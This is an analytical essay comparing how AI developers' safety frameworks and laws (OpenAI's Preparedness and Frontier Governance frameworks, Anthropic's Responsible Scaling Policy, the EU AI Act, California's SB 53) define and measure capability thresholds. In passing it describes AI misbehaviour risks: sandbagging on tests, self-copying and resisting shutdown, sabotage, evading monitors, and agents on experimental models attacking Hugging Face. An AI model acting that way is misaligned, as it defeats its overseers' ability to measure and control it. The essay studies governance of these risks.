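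| Test | Questions and tool tasks that cover five stages of making a biological weapon | Automated tests, followed by expert studies if the result is unclear |
| Consequence | OpenAI needs strong security during development and strong safeguards against misuse before release | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security |

OpenAI's biological threshold compares a novice's chances of building a weapon with those of someone who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. If OpenAI instead compared each model only with the previous one, a series of small improvements could make weapons much easier to build without any single model crossing the threshold.

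OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, which are scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have the capability being tested. The framework gives no figures for these thresholds. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best settings and supporting software available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get it to do. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use existing models.

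The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory trials or tests by outside experts. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two biological thresholds. The lower one resembles OpenAI's. A model reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts a team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Footnotes define most of the terms: the weapon could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes, and the experts might number in the hundreds. The baseline for comparison is a world with only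 the best AI models of 2023.

These details specify the kind of team an assessor should imagine, but not how often that team would have to succeed. Nobody could responsibly run the full experiment, so developers have to test substitutes, such as answers to questions written by specialists, and someone has to judge how well these predict success in a laboratory.

### Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

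The table of thresholds in Anthropic's policy does not include cyberattacks. OpenAI has cyber thresholds, and in August 2026 it had to decide whether its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra's preliminary test results were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule this out.

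The threshold's wording can leave doubt about whether a model meets it. A tester can count the previously unknown flaws that a model finds, but OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened".

The framework calls for OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's actual response was closer to a partial halt. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had stopped Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, but had continued some training and testing that did. It had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

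An outsider can't easily tell whether this complied with the framework. The instruction to halt applies to a model that has reached the threshold, and at that point OpenAI had announced only that Astra might have reached it. The instruction also depends on a Critical standard that OpenAI had not yet written in 2025. The company had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, and was still rewriting it on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

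OpenAI still treated its doubt as a reason for caution. If it had required proof of the ability before taking any action, all work on Astra could have continued while testers argued about the result.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a process in which a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to the public. These reviews are a sensible addition to thresholds that mostly concern release, because a model that is good at hacking can do damage while it is still in training.

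### What developers leave to judgement

OpenAI uses indicative scores to help decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the decision "also reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", such as whether the tests were sound. If the model has crossed it, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's advisory group assesses what is sufficient. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A company under commercial pressure may find it easy to conclude that its evidence is sufficient or its argument strong.

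Developers have practical reasons for this wording. Anthropic's early policy set more numerical requirements, several of which the company later gave up. It called for tests every three months and a sixfold "scaling buffer" between the models already tested and a dangerous threshold. According to Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026), one round of tests in the first year finished three days late, which the company thought worthwhile because the extra time improved the tests. Staff had not designed the tests in one field to establish the buffer, and the company admitted that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. It extended the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer.

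The three-day delay broke a rule but probably made nobody less safe. The buffer is harder to dismiss, because it was meant to stop a model from crossing a threshold between rounds of tests. Anthropic replaced this margin, which it could not measure, with rough estimates. That is more honest but gives outsiders less to check.

Tests chosen in advance can also miss new dangers or indicate danger too early, so in October 2024 Anthropic decided to require an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of a pass on a fixed set of tests. It later dropped its lists of required controls for future models, calling them "overly rigid".

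Anthropic acknowledges that this flexibility has drawbacks. In February 2026 it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. Anthropic also concedes in its current policy that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

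Developers could continue to use judgement but make it easier to examine. OpenAI already commits to publishing test results and its reasoning for major releases. If it also published the indicative scores before testing, readers could see when it had used its judgement to overrule a test result, and in which direction.

### Which dangers get a threshold

In 2025, OpenAI adopted five criteria for the abilities it tracks:

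- There is a plausible path from the ability to severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure the ability with tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- The scenario is bad enough to meet the definition of severe harm.
- People could not already cause the same outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as focusing more sharply on the risks that matter most. Requiring a measure makes each threshold testable, but the criteria also determine which risks create obligations for the developer.

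OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of "Research Categories", partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. The list also includes a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, to undermine its safeguards, and to *sandbag*, which means performing differently in tests than in real use. Each entry has a planned response but no High or Critical level. If a model can copy itself, OpenAI plans to make this a tracked ability, but it doesn't specify what test result would lead to that.

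Sandbagging is a particular problem for the rule because it could make all the other measurements wrong. OpenAI's approach is to either find a testing method that overcomes sandbagging or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's capabilities.

Anthropic handles a similar danger differently, with a threshold for models that have enough access and independence that they could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. Nobody can test precisely whether such sabotage is plausible, but the danger stays on the main list, and Anthropic must discuss it in its regular risk reports.

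OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI itself made the narrower claim that persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria. It said it would address persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

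OpenAI didn't specify which criteria persuasion failed, but several would be hard for it to meet. Propaganda existed long before 2021, damage to public trust builds up gradually, and a manipulated election might not kill anyone. The framework no longer requires OpenAI to test models for persuasion or safeguard against it before release. A hazard log would handle this better because it could keep a row for manipulation, with an owner and an empty cell for the measure, so readers would see that the work was unfinished.

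### Paired limits for ability and safeguards

OpenAI also plans to have staff identify safeguards for each plausible route to severe harm, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and a minimum level of effectiveness. The framework doesn't derive these levels from an amount of harm that society would tolerate. Quantitative risk modelling is an attempt to start from such an amount and set one limit for the model's ability and another for its safeguards.

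A simple calculation shows how the two limits depend on each other. All the figures are invented. Suppose a government tolerates at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a model's help leads to a deadly attack. Let *N* be the number of people who seriously try to get such help each year, *s* the share who get past the safeguards, and *c* the chance that the help then leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened. When the result is small, the chance of at least one attack is about

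*N* × *s* × *c*.

If 50 people try each year, *s* × *c* must be at most 1 in 50,000. The last column of the table uses the rule of three to show how many attempts to defeat the safeguards testers would have to make, with no successes, to support the limit at 95 per cent confidence.

| Chance that full help leads to an attack (*c*) | Largest share who may get past the safeguards (*s*) | Failed test attempts needed |
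|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 150 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 2,500 | 7,500 |

A more capable model therefore needs stronger safeguards even though the government's tolerance hasn't changed. Capability thresholds achieve something similar in steps.

The accuracy of the result depends on its inputs. If 500 people try instead of 50, the safeguards must be ten times as effective. Nobody can measure *c* directly, for the same reason nobody can run the full weapons experiment. The value of *s* may also change suddenly, because the attempts are not independent. Once someone publishes a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to ignore its restrictions, every attacker can use it. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own standard for biological safeguards but won't guarantee it, because attackers continually adapt.

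The advantage of such a calculation over a "strong argument" is that a critic can replace the figure of 50 with a better one and see how much the answer changes. The calculation still can't certify that a model is safe.

### Anthropic's Roadmaps, Risk Reports and dropped pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations if other developers don't.

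Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models that could greatly speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then delay as needed until it could make a strong argument for safety or no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments and Anthropic has yet to match them. In other cases it may pause but doesn't have to.

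A related exception in OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post in thezvi's newsletter on AI, objected that Anthropic had broken promises on which many people had based important decisions. GovAI thought it better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. That is a reasonable defence of the change, but the new commitment is harder to check. Under the old one, an outsider could ask whether Anthropic had trained a model without the required safeguards, whereas the new duty to delay depends partly on what Anthropic believes about its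 competitors, which outsiders can't observe.

Version 3.0 also introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says it will openly grade these goals but does not consider them hard commitments. It also says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it failed to reach it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) lists two goals completed by April 2026. The first was to launch ambitious security research projects, and Anthropic met it by choosing two projects and starting work on them. The second was to write an internal report on how better data retention could improve its safeguards. It is clear when each goal is complete, but both measure work done rather than reduced risk. Anthropic has since replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the two projects.

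Anthropic's Risk Reports come closer to a hazard log. The company must publish one every three to six months, covering its public models and some that only its staff use. For each danger, the report must give evidence about the models' abilities and behaviour, describe the safeguards and assess the residual risk. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and disclose missed Roadmap goals and notable departures from the safeguards described in the previous report. This lets readers compare one report with the next.

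Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 was the first under the new policy and focused on a few catastrophic risks. When Anthropic announced the policy, it said these reports "quantify risk", but the policy itself calls for reasoning and an overall assessment and does not require a number.

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve each report. Outside review is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and has so many important redactions that readers can't judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, may also request an outside review. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the outcome was safe.

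### Measuring a doubled rate of progress

Anthropic's policy counts a model as "highly capable" if it crosses the policy's most quantitative threshold. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which Anthropic defines as a doubling of the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities.

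Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. Suppose developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods in a year, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity is different because it might not double the rate of progress. Automation of research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must point to even greater acceleration.

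Anthropic has revised this definition repeatedly. Readers could take the February 2026 wording to mean productivity, so Anthropic clarified it in April. In July it excluded cases where AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

A few months later, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated how fast Anthropic was progressing. It had access to internal data and staff for 11 weeks and published its report on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported the main results, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* compared them with Anthropic's earlier estimates.

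| Estimate | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, from test scores that include unreleased models | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity with the latest model | About 12 times |

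METR treated the last row as very weak evidence because it came from quick, informal staff polls and because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's speed. Including newer models that Anthropic had not released raised the figure from 1.7 to 1.9, so someone with only the public models would have calculated a lower figure.

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 contains the threshold of 2, so the test scores alone can't show which side Anthropic is on. The policy doesn't specify how confident the company must be. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

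Anthropic's definition requires progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, as well as double the fastest earlier rate over at least three generations of models. The actual rate is 1.9 times the old one, and METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though with much uncertainty. If so, other causes account for 0.18 of the extra 0.9, and progress without AI would have run at 1.18 times the old rate. The actual rate is about 1.6 times that, less than the required double. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger, and that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate real improvement. But progress could speed up further as AI automates more research.

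Readers can't resolve this themselves because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving other developers a guide to going faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy. If Anthropic decides in that report that a model has crossed the threshold, outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report becomes compulsory.

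OpenAI's threshold is much higher than Anthropic's. One sign of Critical self-improvement in OpenAI's framework is that a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, for example four weeks, with that pace sustained for several months. At twice the 2024 pace, which could meet Anthropic's threshold, the same improvement would take about ten weeks.

METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*, also depends heavily on the chosen success rate. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at that rate. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. The upper end of the estimate was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data. If a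 framework set a threshold at "tasks of four hours" without specifying a success rate, a developer could report that the same model had crossed it or had fallen far short.

### A shared limit on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits that all developers could use (The Vanguard USA, 2026). In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he recommended basing them on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, along with other measurements.

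A language model reads text in tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. For a text of *n* tokens, where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, its log-perplexity is

−(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ).

A lower figure means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score about 0.69. The table converts Pachocki's figures into such probabilities, assuming he used natural logarithms.

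| Model | Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability for every token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kinds |

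Under his proposal, developers would agree not to pass a certain score until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers would then agree on the next limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that he did not name a first limit or a date.

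Capability thresholds describe a danger but often lack a precise measure, whereas perplexity is a precise measure that isn't tied to any particular hazard. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Negotiators therefore couldn't use a tolerated level of harm to set a perplexity limit. Perplexity resembles the leading indicators that NASA uses for dangers nobody can describe yet. It could make developers stop and look for new hazards, but they would need separate tests to find them.

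Comparing developers is also difficult, because they train and test on different text. OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, which outsiders don't have. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft was able to report a directly comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because OpenAI let it use the same test data and the two companies divide text into tokens in the same way.

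Splitting the text into tokens differently changes the score. Suppose one developer splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and its model scores 0.80, while another splits it into 200 tokens and its model scores 1.00. Multiplying tokens by score gives 200 in both cases, so the models predict the passage equally well. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested measuring *bits per byte* instead, which would be about 0.29 for both. Developers would still have to agree on a test text and keep it out of their training data.

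A more serious weakness is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki points out that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without improving its score. thezvi observes that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. A limit just below GPT-4's score might have allowed most of that progress. It might also encourage developers to shift effort to later stages of training, where improvements would not count toward the limit.

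Pachocki's last caveat is that the score has a floor, because some text is inherently unpredictable, and nobody knows where that floor is. As models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in ability. If the floor were 0.60, going from 0.99 to 0.94 would remove about an eighth of the avoidable error, while going from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half. Limits at equal intervals would therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability, and developers can't correct the spacing until they know the floor.

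## What the law requires these documents to say

Pachocki's limits would bind only the developers who agreed to them. The European Union and several US states already legally require developers to write some of these documents, and a few clauses in their laws affect how specific the wording has to be. The strictest clauses apply to AI systems with a defined purpose, such as programs that screen job applications. For general-purpose models, lawmakers have mostly let each developer set its own thresholds.

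### Limits chosen before the test

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act (2024) covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and exams. The company that puts such a system on the market must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce these risks until the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

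Before release, the company must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it set in advance and that suit the system's purpose. A company that listed the resume hazard from Govers and colleagues would have to add the missing limit before testing. It might require that the shortlisting rates for equally qualified applicants from two groups differ by at most 2 percentage points. If the program shortlists one applicant in five, a tester needs about 3,100 resumes from each group to measure that difference with a 95 per cent margin of error of 2 points.

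Setting the limit first prevents the company from finding a gap of 4 points and then deciding that 5 is acceptable, but the company can still choose 10 points at the start because the Act contains no figures. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the technical detail, and they are late. That delay was a main reason a July 2026 law postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring programs, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

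Article 9 also has a gap similar to the one in Red Hat's system card. The article covers only risks that the company can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users technical information, so a company could argue that a danger nobody knows how to reduce doesn't belong in the analysis.

Annex IV of the Act lists what the technical file must contain. The list includes:

- the system's version and intended purpose
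- its expected accuracy, overall and for the specific groups it will be used on
- foreseeable unintended outcomes
- an explanation of why the chosen metrics suit the system
- test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed

These entries are similar to the record for the coding agent in the first section, and writing only "tested internally" would not be enough. Authorities can demand the file, but the company doesn't have to publish it. The coding agent probably falls outside these rules, because managing a shop's order database is not one of the Act's high-risk uses.

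### Tiers, margins and conditions in the EU Code

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such risks. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Under the Code, every signatory must assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

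For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how its model could cause the harm. It then defines *risk tiers*, which are much like capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and describe the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. For risks other than the four named ones, the developer may use other criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

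When the developer compares a model with the tiers, it must leave a *safety margin*. The margin should allow for tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do, abilities that improve after the test, and safeguards that work less well than expected. Suppose a tier begins where a model completes 50 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. A developer that has seen scores rise 10 points after release, once users found better methods, could treat 40 per cent as the limit.

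The developer then writes a report for the AI Office explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. The report has to include the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. DeepMind's reviewers similarly asked what observed behaviour would make the scheming argument invalid. A good entry might be "This justification lapses if anyone gets past the biology filter in more than 1 of 500 attempts." An entry such as "if circumstances change materially" would fill the field but be too vague to show when the justification had lapsed.

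The Code allows such entries. It requires measurable tiers but lets developers express their risk estimates in words, and it does not set any of the limits.

### A bounded definition in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its most extensive requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

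The most specific part of the law is its definition of *catastrophic risk*. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the behaviours that La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that the model carries out autonomously, or escape from the control of its developer or user.

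After an accident, people could count the injured and add up the damage, but some cases would still be hard to classify. If a model acting alone defrauded 200,000 people of $10,000 each, the total loss would be $2 billion, but a court would have to decide whether that was one incident or 200,000. The definition excludes damage that builds up over many incidents, such as a gradual loss of trust in elections.

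The law is much less specific about what developers must promise. Each large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches a list of topics, including its thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and response to incidents. A California Assembly committee noted in its analysis that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers only had to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. A framework could therefore cover every required topic without including any numbers.

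Before releasing a model, the developer must also publish a transparency report with the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that developers may redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires somewhat more. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a framework must "describe in detail" how the developer will evaluate whether its models could pose a catastrophic risk. The words "in detail" give New York officials grounds to reject a framework that only lists its topics, but the phrase doesn't specify how much detail is enough. Illinois has a similar law that also requires independent audits.

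### OpenAI's framework against these texts

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. The document serves as the company's framework under California's law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the new document applied the relevant parts to specific legal duties.

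The two documents define severe harm differently. The Preparedness Framework's definition starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, whereas the new framework's includes risks of "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion" in damage or losses from a single incident. The new definition is close to California's but omits serious injuries. If a model's advice led to an attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 200, the attack would exceed California's threshold but not the one in OpenAI's new framework. OpenAI may well intend to count such an attack, since its definition says "including" before the figures, but a reader can't tell from the text.

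The framework has three tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. The lowest tier for each risk describes models with limited abilities. The table covers the other six tiers and shows what an outsider could do with each description.

| Tier | Ability described | Could an outsider test it? | What the description leaves open |
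|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, 2 | Automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Yes, on a network built for the test | How well defended the targets are, and how often the model must succeed |
| Cyber, 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out novel attacks from a general goal | Partly, on copies of real software | How many systems count as "many" |
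| Weapons, 2 | Gives novices "meaningful" help to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Partly, with volunteers and harmless laboratory tasks | How large an improvement is "meaningful" |
| Weapons, 3 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological one unaided | No, because the full test would mean making the weapon | Which harmless substitute tasks would be enough |
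| Loss of control, 2 | Matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection | Yes, by telling the model to hide flaws in software and asking experts to find them | What share of the flaws must escape |
| Loss of control, 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion | Only partly, because a monitor that finds nothing may have missed the evasion | How often monitoring must fail |

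OpenAI's tables of cyber and weapons tiers contain no figures, although it describes the cyber tiers as "measurable thresholds" and says that the weapons tiers quantify the model's capabilities. Suppose researchers give 50 volunteers the model and another 50 the tools of 2021. If 12 people in the first group and 5 in the second complete a harmless laboratory task, the researchers can report a gain of 14 percentage points, but they can't say whether the model has reached tier 2, because OpenAI hasn't said how large a gain that tier requires.

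The examples given for each tier don't always distinguish it from the next. At tier 1 for weapons, a model "troubleshoots common failure modes without prompting" and gives step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. At tier 2, it "enables accurate and successful troubleshooting". A tester who sees the model help fix a failed experiment could assign the model to either tier. The tiers differ mostly in whether a non-specialist could have found the same help elsewhere, which the tester would have to investigate separately.

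Like OpenAI's own testers, an outsider would need a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a low score on the public version could come from its safeguards.

OpenAI's public document doesn't describe a risk tier for manipulation, although the Code doesn't let a signatory replace tiers with other criteria for that risk. It calls OpenAI's approach "exploratory" and says that "this risk tier" may change substantially. The document is only a summary, so the full version for the AI Office may contain more. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand against dangers such as influence campaigns. This is plausible, because a campaign depends on how many accounts its organisers run and whom they reach. But OpenAI could still set a measurable goal for monitoring, such as promising to find campaigns of more than 100 accounts within a week.

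As in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI doesn't give the test scores that would indicate a new tier, and the final decision rests on "holistic judgment". As its one example of a safety margin, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. This rule is cautious, and outsiders can partly check it whenever OpenAI discloses such doubt about a model. The public framework doesn't include an estimate of when OpenAI will reach the next tier.

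OpenAI commits to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold. Its examples of what would lead it to update a model's report include a serious incident and further training that materially changes the model's capabilities.

The framework's scope may be its least clear limit. Its assessment process covers models OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models in internal use that might get around oversight, but OpenAI doesn't specify which cases. That omission matters because, in July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face.

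### Why a specific promise can cost more

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calls it "legally unclear" what counts as a violation. The risk of being fined under an unclear standard gives developers a reason to write less in their frameworks.

A company that writes a more useful document, with measurable promises, can face more legal risk than one that writes a vague document, even if their models are equally dangerous. For example, one company might promise to try at least 500 jailbreaks on every model and to release it only if no more than 5 succeed, while another promises "appropriate testing" and "sufficient safeguards". If both then tried 400 jailbreaks, saw 8 succeed, and released their models anyway, the state could easily show that the first company had broken two promises.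 To fine the second, it would have to persuade a court that 400 attempts were not appropriate or that the safeguards were not sufficient, and the company would bring its own experts to argue otherwise.

A developer probably worries less about the fine than about an official finding that it broke a safety promise. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that only just meets the $500 million revenue threshold, but such a finding could cost it far more through lost customers and other lawsuits.

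OpenAI's use of two documents may reduce its legal exposure. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its frontier AI framework, and OpenAI has designated the new document as that framework. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework would be harder to enforce under that requirement. The separation is defensible, because a company that risked a fine for missing any ambitious internal goal would soon stop publishing such goals. OpenAI says it will continue to use the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law.

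It is also harder for employees and journalists to show that a company has broken a vague promise. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An employee at the first company can report that the team tried only 400 jailbreaks, while an employee at the second has to argue that the testing was inappropriate.

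Removing the penalty would remove the reason to be vague, but also one of the reasons to keep the promise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found AI companies had fulfilled some of their earlier voluntary commitments much better than others.

### Disputes over wording

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied.

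Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the side that wrote it. SB 53 has no such rule for safety frameworks. If courts accept any reasonable reading a developer offers, the developer benefits from its own unclear drafting. If they always choose the strictest reading, developers will probably promise less.

California's precise definitions may exclude incidents like the July attack. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the threshold as high, because an incident mostly has to involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophe that has actually happened. An agent that breaks into another company's servers without injuring anyone may not qualify. A vaguer definition might have covered the attack, but it might also have caused more arguments about which minor faults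 to report.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over that attack and similar incidents. The suit's two claims rest on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community. Neither is brought directly under SB 53. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies.

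Part of the case depends on how literally a court takes OpenAI's assurances. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. "Strict control" is hard to disprove, but "constant oversight" is easier to check against events, since OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face informed it days later. So even a general reassurance can create legal risk if it contains one checkable word, and a cautious lawyer might advise the company to delete that word.

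OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He also pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the incident (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court had ruled on the state's claims when it filed them.

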